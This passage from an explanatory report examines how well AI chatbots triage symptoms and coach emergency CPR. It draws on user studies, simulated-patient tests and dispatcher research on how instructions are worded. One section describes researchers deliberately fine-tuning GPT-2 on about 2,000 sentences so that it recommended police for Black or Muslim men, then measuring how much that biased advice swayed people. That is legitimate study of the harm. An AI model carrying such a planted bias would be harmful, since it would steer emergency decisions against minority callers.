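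Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

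An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned the right condition. At best, about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition named one in their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were right, so they were hardly better at picking out the good suggestions than chance. One participant explained a choice by writing "the AI seemed pretty confident", but ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

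The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In another two, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, told the participant to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, instead of 999, the UK one.

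In one example, two participants described the brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Sudden onset is an important clue to a haemorrhage, so the two messages differed more than they seem to. The advice to lie down was still wrong, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began.

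Some participants corrected the model, but a user can do this only after noticing that something is wrong. In one case, Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and the user redirected the conversation and reached the right answer.

### Why exams and simulated users missed the problem

Developers often cite medical exam scores as evidence that a model is ready for health questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a standard set of licensing-exam questions. The models usually passed, but their scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

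The participants lost information when they explained the problem to the model and when they acted on its reply, and the exam includes neither step. A MedQA question already contains the relevant facts, and the model only has to choose an answer from a list.

Simulated users are language models that play the patient, and they are meant to restore the conversation that a test would otherwise leave out. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It then consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario, in 300 conversations overall. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, clearly better than the real participants.

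The simulated patients also behaved much more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition either all ten times or never.

A simulation that overestimated every model's performance could still be useful if it showed which scenarios real people would struggle with. The researchers tested this with a regression, which estimates how much human accuracy rises as simulated accuracy rises. A coefficient of 1 would mean that real users scored ten points higher on scenarios where simulated users scored ten points higher, and a coefficient of 0 would mean no relationship.

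| Model consulted | Coefficient for disposition | Coefficient for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

A score ten points higher in the simulation went with a score only two or three points higher among real users for disposition, and no higher for conditions. These estimates are rough because each coefficient comes from just ten scenarios, but even the upper ends of their margins of error are not much above 0.6.

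A likely reason is that simulated users are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks that users asked AI agents to do. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. AI agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. A simulated patient who answers every question clearly would make a triage chatbot look better in the same way, although the tasks in this study were not medical.

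Better simulators may be possible. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of research on simulated environments, describes one project that trained its simulated users on real conversations with chatbots. Assistants performed substantially worse with these users, which suggests that more cooperative simulators had made them look better than they were. The survey also covers a study of retail tasks in which simulators imitated some demographic and dialect groups less faithfully than others. In a health test, an average score could therefore hide poor results for the callers whom the simulator imitates worst. Dispatch researchers have built simulators for emergency calls, and these also need to be compared with real callers.

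### How far the results apply today

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge and recognised nearly all of the same emergencies in the tests with complete cases. That should reduce wrong suggestions, but it will not help much if a user leaves out the decisive symptom and the model never prompts for it.

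The participants were also calm. They could reread a written description of their symptoms on the screen at any time, and still left things out. A person in pain, or one watching a relative struggle to breathe, may well do worse. But real patients know things about their own bodies that no scenario contains, and they have a stronger reason to persist than participants who were paid £2.25. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

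The scoring of dispositions was strict, so someone who chose an ambulance when the emergency department was enough counted as wrong, just like someone who chose to stay at home. The 43% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 57% of answers would have put a patient in danger.

### How one question can change the disposition

Suppose a student types that he has a terrible headache, that the lights are hurting his eyes and that he is thinking of lying down. These symptoms fit a migraine, so a chatbot that replied at once might suggest a dark room, water and a painkiller. A better reply would first ask whether the headache built up gradually or was at its worst almost immediately. If the student answers that it hit him all at once in the cinema, the right advice changes from self-care to emergency care. If he answers that it has been building since lunch and feels like his usual migraines,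 the chatbot can reasonably advise rest and explain clearly what should make him call for help.

A hypothetical example shows why asking whether a headache was sudden is worth the delay. Suppose 1,000 people send the same first message about a headache, and the cause is dangerous for 30 of them. Suppose also that the headache was sudden for 24 of those 30 and for 97 of the other 970.

| Answer | People | Dangerous cause | Probability of danger |
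|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Sudden | 121 | 24 | about 20% |
| Gradual | 879 | 6 | 0.7% |

If a missed emergency counts ten times as much as an unnecessary visit, as before, the threshold for emergency care is about a 9% chance of a dangerous cause. Without the question, everyone's chance is 3%, so all 30 people with a dangerous cause would be told to rest. Asking it puts 24 of them above the threshold but also leads to 97 unnecessary visits. Asking what the student ate at the cinema would probably leave everyone below 9%, so it would take time without changing the advice.

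In this example, six people with a dangerous cause still answer "gradual", so one question is rarely enough. The chatbot would also need to ask about a stiff neck, fever, confusion and weakness. But if the first message describes a likely emergency, the chatbot should tell the user to call for help before asking anything else.

### Do newer chatbots ask?

Newer models often ask questions, but they tend to give advice first. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy". The chatbot replies with a mix of self-care advice and emergency warnings, and asks its most important question only at the end, where a dizzy person may not get to it. If the user also had weakness on one side of the body, they would need an ambulance, but if they had skipped a meal and recovered quickly, they might need only self-care.

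*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested this opening exchange in July 2026 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its four cases each begin with a short, misleadingly harmless message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Later messages reveal that this patient has diabetes, skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which together suggest ketoacidosis.

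In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models treated the vomiting as food poisoning or dehydration, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medication. They were more careful when the first message sounded alarming. In response to "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions.

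The researchers then added a general instruction telling the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. First replies with premature self-care advice fell from 9 to 0, and first replies with at least three questions relevant to urgency rose from 8 to all 12.

Asking more questions did not always uncover the important fact. Hua and colleagues reran two of the cases with a simulated patient who revealed medical details only when asked. Before the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, diabetes came up in 1 of 3 conversations without the instruction and in 0 of 3 with it. In the other case, the patient had a sore calf that might have been a blood clot, and their recent long car journey came up in all six conversations.

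The vomiting patient had offered a diagnosis, and the models seem to have relied on it. Emergency call-takers' scripts guard against this. Their fixed question about breathing might have revealed the ketoacidosis even though neither the patient nor the models had identified diabetes as a possibility.

Once the patients had disclosed the decisive facts, every model recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care. The final advice was usually cautious with or without the instruction, so the study doesn't show that current chatbots generally miss emergencies. It used only four cases, with one run per model in each condition, and included no real patients. Hua and colleagues note that studies using real patients' messages are still less common than tests with exam questions or written cases. Strong scores on those tests can't show whether people now get better advice than Bean and colleagues'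 participants did.

### Systems that follow a set of questions

Another approach is to have flowcharts determine which questions the chatbot asks. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. One part finds suitable flowcharts, another interprets the patient's answers and decides which branch to follow, and a third writes the messages. In simulated conversations, the chatbot followed the flowcharts correctly 99.1% of the time.

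Choosing the flowchart was harder. The right one was among the system's top three suggestions in 95.3% of 2,000 tests, so about one patient in 20 would not have been offered it. If a patient described a heart attack as indigestion, the system could follow the flowchart for stomach upsets perfectly and still miss the heart attack.

*ALLMTS* (2026) uses the guidelines nurses follow for telephone triage. It selects a guideline, works through the assessment questions and takes the disposition from the first question answered yes. On 566 synthetic cases, it chose the right disposition 95% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model without the guidelines. On 50 of those cases, it reached 98%, compared with 94.4% for a panel of five nurses.

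These results show that fixed questions can make a model much more accurate when it has a good description of the patient. But ALLMTS looks for the answers in a short note about the caller instead of asking the caller. The researchers also wrote the test cases to match particular guideline questions, which probably makes the task easier than interpreting a worried person's account.

### What Microsoft's diagnostic system adds

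The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has the strongest results of any AI system that chooses its own questions. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI examines all of a patient's information at once, while MAI-DxO chooses what to ask, updates its possible diagnoses after each answer and then chooses which tests to order.

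*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a single language model plays five doctors. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, one picks tests to distinguish between them, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one keeps costs down, and one checks for errors. After each round, the panel asks more questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

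The team tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with a summary of two or three sentences, and a second language model, called the gatekeeper, held the rest of the case file and released findings only on request. In this early version of the study, GPT-4o working without the panel correctly diagnosed 49.3% of cases, and the newer o3 diagnosed 78.6%. Adding the panel to o3 raised accuracy slightly, to 79.9%, but cut the average cost of tests and visits from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. A more expensive configuration reached 85.5%.

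Doctors scored 20% on the same kind of task, but Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy pointed out in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that the study included only 21 doctors, who had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The version published in *Science* in October 2026 partly addressed this criticism. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. Microsoft did not compare it with teams of specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases.

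MAI-DxO is good evidence that AI can gather information step by step and reach the right diagnosis. It does not show that better questioning closes the gap that Bean and colleagues found, because the gatekeeper replaced the patient. The gatekeeper had the complete file, could interpret every medical term and replied in clinical language. A real patient might forget a skipped injection, misunderstand a question or stop reading halfway through a long reply. MAI-DxO also had to name a disease, often for someone already in hospital, rather than persuade anyone to go there.

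Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO, and to compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. The company has not announced a start date. The study should show how well the system's questions work with people who are ill and may be frightened. But hospital patients have already sought care, so the study will show less about people at home who are still deciding whether to seek it.

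## How does the wording of instructions change what people do?

A chatbot that asks the right questions and reaches the right disposition still has to get someone to act on it. If a reply about chest pain spends three paragraphs on muscle strain and indigestion before it mentions an ambulance, the reader may stop reading before then. "You may want to consider seeking care" makes an urgent step sound optional. "This is most likely nothing serious", placed after a warning, gives frightened people who want to wait an excuse to do so, much like the replies that named early ketoacidosis but still advised a doctor's appointment. A reply can also be too long, arrive too slowly, or go unread because the user is giving chest compressions.

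Recorded emergency calls are the best evidence of how much wording matters, because researchers can often hear whether and when the caller starts CPR.

### Where the time goes on a real call

*What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) timed 200 randomly chosen calls to the Scottish Ambulance Service in which a call-taker gave CPR instructions. After the caller confirmed that the patient was unconscious and not breathing normally, the median time to the first chest compression was 151 seconds. The paper cites an estimate that the chance of survival falls by 10% with every minute without CPR.

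They treated CPR as two tasks, getting the patient flat on the floor and starting compressions. Getting the patient flat took a median of 40 seconds after the instruction, and more than 11 minutes in one call. Starting compressions took a median of 50 seconds after the instruction. Callers got stuck on the two tasks for partly different reasons.

| What the caller expressed | Task | Median time with this problem | Median time without it |
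|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is too heavy | Laying the patient flat | 136 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Fear of doing harm | Laying the patient flat | 92 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Being upset | Laying the patient flat | 65 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Not knowing how to do CPR | Starting compressions | 127 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Fear of doing harm | Starting compressions | 110 seconds | 51 seconds |

Some of these groups are small. Only 8% of callers said they did not know how to do CPR, so the 127-second figure is rough. But the pattern is useful to anyone writing instructions. Telling a woman to start CPR doesn't help if she can't get her husband off the bed. She needs advice about moving him first, and then about where to put her hands.

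Nearly half the calls had a communication problem, such as a bad line or a caller who had to put the phone down to follow an instruction. A caller who has put the phone down can still hear instructions on speakerphone, but would need someone else to read out text.

Chatbots' replies also tend to be long. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patients' questions to four general-purpose models in July 2025. The average reply ranged from 215 words for Claude Sonnet 4 to 785 for Grok 3. At 240 words a minute, the shorter reply would take just under a minute to read and the longer one more than three minutes. A voice agent speaking 150 words a minute would need nearly a minute and a half for the shorter reply and over five minutes for the longer one. Most of the questions were not emergencies,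 and replies may well be shorter when somebody has collapsed, but designers can't count on that.

### "Do you want to do CPR?"

Small changes in how dispatchers phrase instructions are associated with large differences in how often callers agree to follow them. *‘We're going to do CPR’* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) examined 424 emergency calls in which the dispatcher had recognised a cardiac arrest and the caller was with the patient. When dispatchers asked whether the caller wanted to do CPR, 43% of callers agreed. The figure was 84% when dispatchers described CPR as something "we need to do", and 97% when they said "we are going to do CPR".

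Asking callers whether they are willing to help makes it acceptable to say no, and leaves them to decide, while frightened, whether they are up to it. Announcing the next step treats the decision as made, and saying "we" lets callers know they won't be doing it alone.

However, the dispatchers chose their own words. Some may have asked "do you want to" because the caller already sounded reluctant, which would make the question look less effective than it is. A service that retrained its staff should therefore expect to gain less than 54 percentage points. Still, the change costs nothing, and there seems to be little reason to keep phrasing the instruction as a question.

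Persistence also seems to help. Of 66 callers who at first declined, 25 agreed after the dispatcher had tried several times. A chatbot that took the first "I can't" as final and moved on to general advice might not have persuaded any of those 25.

The second attempt probably works better if it addresses the caller's actual objection, since repeating that CPR is safe would not answer a caller who thinks it is pointless. *The psychological and behavioural factors associated with laypeople initiating CPR*, a systematic review, looked at calls in which people hesitated or refused. Riou's team analysed a later set of calls, and half involved a belief that CPR was futile, for example because the patient seemed already dead. In another study, fear of doing harm came up in only 3% of the calls.

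In *Saving lives, saving face*, Marzuki, Cummins and colleagues transcribed body-camera recordings of the first five minutes of 40 real resuscitations in Edinburgh. The paramedics gave each other 1,234 instructions and softened about three-quarters of them. Adding "please" did little harm. Turning an order into a question or a suggestion made it longer and sometimes delayed action because colleagues were unsure whether to act.

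The same researchers review experiments on the wording of instructions. People did better CPR when the instruction changed from "Push hard, at least 5 cm" to "Push as hard as you can", perhaps because rescuers can't measure five centimetres on someone's chest. In another experiment, a much longer description of where to kneel and how to find the right spot led to fewer hand-placement errors than instructions such as "the centre of your chest". Extra words are therefore worth the time when they describe something the rescuer can see or feel.

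### When the advice is wrong

Firm wording makes people more likely to follow bad advice too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this online with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions told them to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

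The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants had no AI advice. The other four saw the output of a language model that was either biased or unbiased, in one of two styles. In the direct style, participants saw a recommendation to call for police or medical help, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". In the descriptive style, they saw a flag if the model had marked the call for risk of violence, and no flag if its output was medical help.

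The team made the model biased on purpose, and they point out how easy this was. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, further on about 2,000 short sentences until it suggested calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men.

The table gives odds ratios for choosing the police. A value of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference. If participants chose the police for 30% of the white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they chose the police for about 40% of the Black men.

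| AI advice | Clinicians, Black man | Clinicians, Muslim man | Lay people, Black man | Lay people, Muslim man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant differences, and they did so in all four columns. Clinical training did not visibly protect people from their influence.

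The last row alone is weaker evidence than it looks. For clinicians judging Black men, the margin of error around the flag's 1.12 runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 for recommendations. Adam and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a second analysis, which measured how much a suggestion of police help changed the odds that participants would choose the police. With the biased model, a recommendation multiplied the odds by 2.82 for clinicians and 3.82 for lay people. A flag left the odds roughly unchanged for both groups, at 0.87 and 0.99, and these margins of error don't overlap with those for recommendations.

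But the flags protected people from a biased model mainly because people paid less attention to them, so they also did little when the model was unbiased. The unbiased flag raised clinicians' odds by a factor of 1.57, compared with 2.74 for the unbiased recommendation. For lay people the flag's factor was 1.18, which could have been no effect.

This suggests different wording for different roles. A call-taker has evidence from listening to the caller, and a flag leaves them room to use it. A man alone with his collapsed father has much less to go on. He needs to be told what to do, and "This may indicate a cardiac arrest" would leave him to work that out himself.

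The experiment is limited evidence about real dispatch because participants read summaries at their own pace and were told the man's race outright. Stating his race may have put them on guard against their own prejudices in a way that a name or an accent would not.

Flags can also do harm when attached to a person rather than a call. *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems in policing*, a review of alert systems used in mental health crises, describes a study in which people with a mental health flag were more likely to be charged and spent longer in custody than people without a flag. The two groups' situations may already have differed, but the finding is a reason not to assume that descriptive labels are neutral.

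### When every reply says to see a doctor

Most chatbots accompany health advice with a disclaimer or a referral. Reis and colleagues examined whether this safety wording gets stronger as the case becomes more urgent. A doctor and a psychologist rated the urgency of the 227 questions, which came from online consultation sites, as low for 77, intermediate for 110 and high for 40. The team then graded all 908 replies on a five-step scale, from lowest to highest: no disclaimer, a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if things got worse, plain advice to see a doctor, and advice to see a doctor urgently.

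All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions, and 97% of replies recommended a medical professional in some form. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and GPT-4o told the user plainly or urgently to see a doctor in 88–89% of replies, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 74%. Only 4 of the 160 replies to high-urgency questions lacked a plain or urgent referral.

These results are less reassuring because GPT-4o's advice distinguished so little between cases. It gave most of the low-urgency patients the same plain "see a doctor" that it gave the intermediate ones. It used the urgent wording in only 23 replies, 2 of them to low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients did not get it. Not all of those 40 needed help within the hour, because the category included anyone who needed a timely consultation. Even so, someone whom a chatbot has already told to see a doctor about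 a rash and a sore knee has little reason to treat a third such reply as urgent.

The scoring also ignored where in a reply a referral appeared. The strongest referral set the grade, so "go to the emergency department" counted the same in the first line as in the last line of an 800-word answer. Reis and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not check whether the medical advice was right. Another language model, GPT-4o, did most of the grading, and its agreement with two doctors was only moderate for some models' replies.

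It is unclear whether disclaimers change behaviour at all. One study suggests that disclaimers alone hardly affect users, while in another, people who heard one were more likely to contact a professional. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" gives the reader nothing to do, whereas "I can't examine you, and this needs an examination tonight" at least connects the limitation to an action.

### From voice assistants to CPR coaches

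Voice assistants on phones and smart speakers were the first tools people tried for first-aid coaching. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* describes an early test of the assistants' CPR directions. The researchers recommended relying on emergency services instead.

Language models then brought far more medical knowledge. In June 2025, Genc, Bulut and colleagues gave four models a 50-question exam for health professionals, three times each (*Differential performance of large language models in advanced cardiac life support assessment*, 2026). All four had perfect scores on plain factual questions. GPT-4o answered every question on the exam correctly every time, while DeepSeek R1 got 35 of the 50 right, largely because it failed all the questions with images.

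An exam like this can't show whether a model would tell a parent to phone for help. Genc and colleagues mention an earlier test in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 correctly identified children's emergencies in 94% of cases but advised calling the emergency services in only 54%.

UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports a May 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that first tested the CPR instructions that popular chatbots gave in simulated emergencies. On average, the chatbots covered 90% of the basic steps, such as where and how fast to press, ranging from 79% for Gemini to 97% for Grok and Claude. They covered 70% of the finer points that improve survival, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions.

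The team then built ChatCPR, an open-source coach based on dispatchers' training materials, and compared it with the dispatchers in 12 recorded 911 calls.

| | Basic steps covered | Finer points covered |
|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbots, simulated cases | 90% | 70% |
| Dispatchers, 12 real calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, same 12 calls | 100% | 99% |

ChatCPR outscored the dispatcher in every call, by a margin too large to dismiss. But the score measures whether an instruction was given, and ChatCPR never had to get anyone to follow one. The dispatchers were talking to real people who cried, argued and put the phone down. Most of the delay in the Scottish calls came after the instruction, while callers struggled to move the patient or worked up the nerve to begin. A coach that recites every item on the checklist could make that delay longer.

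The researchers present ChatCPR as a support for dispatchers and want real-world trials before anyone relies on it. A sensible first use would be to remind call-takers to mention recoil if they forget, since they can judge whether to bring it up at that point.

### A first-aid assistant without a signal

Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, studied a harder setting, with no signal and no ambulance nearby. They took Gemma 2B, a small language model that fits on a phone, and trained it further on 5,550 first-aid questions and answers. They compared seven versions of the system on 41 new questions about emergencies such as bleeding, choking, burns and snake bites.

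Each question had a reference answer based on the guidelines of the Australian and New Zealand resuscitation committee and reviewed by a medical professional. Four large language models scored the answers from 0 to 5 without being told which version had written them. A 5 meant a lay person could follow the answer from start to finish without help. An answer with only advice to call emergency services could score at most 2, because in this setting nobody would come.

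Any of twelve dangerous errors capped an answer's score at 1, however good the rest of it was. These errors included pulling out an object embedded in a wound, giving food or water to an unconscious person, removing a tourniquet, and continuing to press on a limb wound after pressure had clearly failed. To check the judges, the researchers mixed in 45 control answers, including 6 with a dangerous instruction added deliberately. All four judges scored every control in the right range and caught all 6 dangerous instructions.

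| Version | Mean score, all 41 questions | Mean score, 11 life-threatening questions | Answers at least one judge flagged as dangerous | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 | 1.11 | 16 | 134 words |
| With first-aid training | 2.34 | 1.98 | 9 | 43 words |
| With training and a safety check | 2.32 | 2.11 | 9 | 42 words |
| With training and a retrieved example | 2.51 | 2.16 | 8 | 43 words |
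| Original model with a retrieved example | 1.39 | 1.14 | 19 | 162 words |

Training helped a great deal, and a medical professional who scored 40 of the answers blind ranked the versions in the same order as the AI judges. The best version still averaged half the available marks and did worse on questions where a life was at stake. No judge gave any of its answers a 5. The shorter answers scored higher, but training changed their content as well as their length, so the comparison can't show whether brevity helped.

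Two failures illustrate the low scores. When asked about a forearm wound that was still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure, the trained model advised pressing for another 10 to 20 minutes and then repeating, and it never mentioned a tourniquet. When asked about a conscious adult who was choking, it went straight to CPR and skipped the back blows and chest thrusts that the guidelines require. Both answers are more dangerous because they are short, confident and easy to follow.

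The training data probably explains part of this. Tourniquets appeared in only 5 of the 4,441 training answers, and none gave the position the guidelines specify. For choking, 41 answers recommended abdominal thrusts, which the Australian and New Zealand guidelines reject, and one mentioned chest thrusts. Guidelines elsewhere do teach abdominal thrusts, so whether a coach's advice is correct may depend on the country.

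In the safety check, the same small model labeled each answer safe or unsafe in a second pass and replaced the unsafe ones with a stock message about keeping the person still and watching their breathing. That message has no advice on stopping bleeding, so someone with a bleeding arm would be no better off.

On a Pixel 7 Pro phone with no connection, the first text appeared after an average of 6.86 seconds and the full answer after 14.88 seconds, about the time it takes to give 25 compressions at 100 a minute. That delay is tolerable once, at the start, but it would be a serious problem if the rescuer had to stop and type a new question at every step. The test used single questions, so it did not examine this. Gemma 2B is also a small model from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the large models that people can reach when they have a signal. Salvi and colleagues call the system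 a research prototype that is not ready for emergencies.

### Rewriting a reply about a collapsed adult

Suppose a man in the United States types that his father has just collapsed in the kitchen and isn't responding. An invented but fairly typical chatbot reply might read like this:

> I'm sorry to hear this. That must be very frightening. People collapse for many reasons, including fainting, dehydration, low blood sugar, a seizure or a heart problem. Here are some steps you can take:
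>
> 1. Stay calm and make sure the area is safe.
> 2. Gently shake his shoulder and ask if he is OK.
> 3. Check his pulse and breathing.
> 4. Loosen any tight clothing.
> 5. If he does not respond or is not breathing normally, you may want to call emergency services and consider starting CPR if you are trained.
>
> Most people who faint recover within a minute or two. I am not a doctor, so please consult a medical professional.

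Hardly anything in it is false, and a checklist would give it credit for both the call and the CPR. But the word "call" is the 77th word, about half a minute in if a voice agent reads the reply aloud. A better version would be:

> Call 911 now. Put the phone on speaker, next to him. Lay him flat on his back on the floor. Is he breathing normally? Gasping does not count. If he isn't breathing normally, you are going to do CPR. Put both hands in the middle of his chest, one on top of the other. Push as hard as you can, about twice a second. Let the chest come back up after each push. Keep going until help takes over. The call-taker will stay with you and tell you what to do.

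The father is unresponsive, which is reason enough to call first. ERC (2025), the European Resuscitation Council's draft guideline, puts the call before any check of breathing when a person is unconscious. In the final text, which Certifico reproduces, the rescuer checks breathing while waiting for the call to be answered, and the dispatcher helps if breathing is hard to judge. American advice is much the same. In an interview with CHEST Physician about the 2025 American Heart Association guidelines, Dr Panchal summed up the first response as "Call 911, and push hard and fast".

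Also, if the son has only one phone, making the call may take the chatbot off the screen, and he may never read the second line. The first line therefore has to be enough by itself. It also has to give the right number for the country he is in, which one chatbot in the Oxford experiment failed to do.

Using speakerphone frees the son's hands. Laying his father flat gets its own line because it is a separate task that can delay people for minutes. The instructions no longer include a check for a response, because the son has already said there is none, or a pulse check, because call-takers' opening questions don't include one. They keep the breathing check and warn about gasping because callers often find abnormal breathing hard to describe.

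The revised instructions replace "you may want to" with "you are going to", the closest a chatbot can honestly get to the dispatchers' "we". Nobody knows whether the phrase works as well on a screen as it does in a human voice. The revision also drops "if you are trained", which gives untrained people a reason not to start, even though call-takers teach untrained people every day. It replaces any mention of centimetres with "push as hard as you can".

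The new version omits the list of causes because none of them changes what the son should do next. The remark about fainting was the most harmful line in the original because it encourages him to wait a minute or two. The new version keeps one reassurance, that somebody will stay with him, because it makes it easier for him to act. The disclaimer isn't needed because the reply already sends him to a person who can take over.

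This version is for an adult who has collapsed without an obvious cause. For a drowning, the Australian and New Zealand guidelines recommend rescue breaths before compressions, so the chatbot should reply differently if the user mentions water. A developer could test the two versions by giving each to a separate group in a staged emergency with a manikin and timing how long people take to phone for help and begin CPR.

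### Do blunt instructions cause over-triage?

A chatbot that gives orders will sometimes tell people to call an ambulance for someone who doesn't need one, and they will obey. Softer wording is a poor way to limit the damage.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the chatbot advised an ambulance for 45 who needed one and 190 who did not. Suppose hedged advice persuades 40% of people to call and plain advice persuades 80%.

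| Wording | Needed ambulances called | Unneeded ambulances called |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 18 | 76 |
| Plain | 36 | 152 |

Hedging halves both the unneeded calls and the needed ones, so there are still about four unneeded calls for every needed one. The ratio would improve if people who are really ill were more likely to call despite the hedging, but the Oxford participants' tendency to underestimate urgency makes that seem unlikely. A better question about the symptoms would improve the ratio, so a chatbot that doesn't know enough to give a plain instruction should ask that question instead of giving a vague answer.

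In a suspected cardiac arrest, waiting for certainty does more harm than a false alarm. HMP Global Learning Network's *How to Make the Most of Your Dispatch CPR Instructions* describes the approach in Seattle and King County, where a patient who is unresponsive and not breathing normally gets CPR at once and dispatchers work out the details later. This approach doesn't suit a headache or a sore stomach, where the first message rarely gives enough information to decide what to do and a command would be an overconfident guess. The biased recommendations about the police show the harm such commands can do.

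Instructions can omit some context, which partly answers the other half of the objection, that short commands leave out useful context. Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, reviewed 58 studies of real calls, including a Japanese comparison in which a newer, simpler procedure was associated with more CPR. It dropped the "look, listen and feel" check for breathing and asked untrained callers for compressions only.

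Encouragement is worth keeping in instructions. *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, an interview study of ambulance call-takers, quotes one who tells scared callers, "I'm going to be here with you". Dispatchers in the Copenhagen region also seem to encourage distressed callers. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state* compared 211 distressed callers with 444 calmer ones and found that dispatchers were more likely to encourage the distressed group and to coach them on speed and depth. Once the dispatcher had recognised the arrest, compressions began in 76.8% of the distressed callers' cases and 73.9% of the others. The distressed callers took slightly longer to start, 164 seconds against 146, but that difference may be due to chance. The study can't show that encouragement is why the two groups had similar results,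 but it does show that a panicking caller can still be coached.

Polite wording may not make instructions less effective. Marzuki and colleagues cite a simulation in which the medical trainees who performed better used more softened instructions, perhaps because people understand "Could you pass me that?" as a request. A chatbot can say "please" as long as the sentence still contains one clear action.

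Some people will have a good reason to refuse to give CPR. One interviewed call-taker recalled a man whose wife was in her nineties and had severe lung disease. He seemed to want her to die peacefully instead of being dragged onto the floor, and the call-taker recognized this and stopped pressing him. A chatbot with a fixed script would have kept telling him to do chest compressions.

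## How well does AI perform on emergency and non-emergency calls?

Software that listens to emergency calls can detect cardiac arrests that call-takers miss. In a randomised trial, however, call-takers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't. Voice agents on non-emergency lines have answered tens of thousands of calls. The counties and companies behind them mostly report how many calls the agents completed, a figure that gives little indication of how many emergencies the agents missed.

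### From the caller's voice to a response

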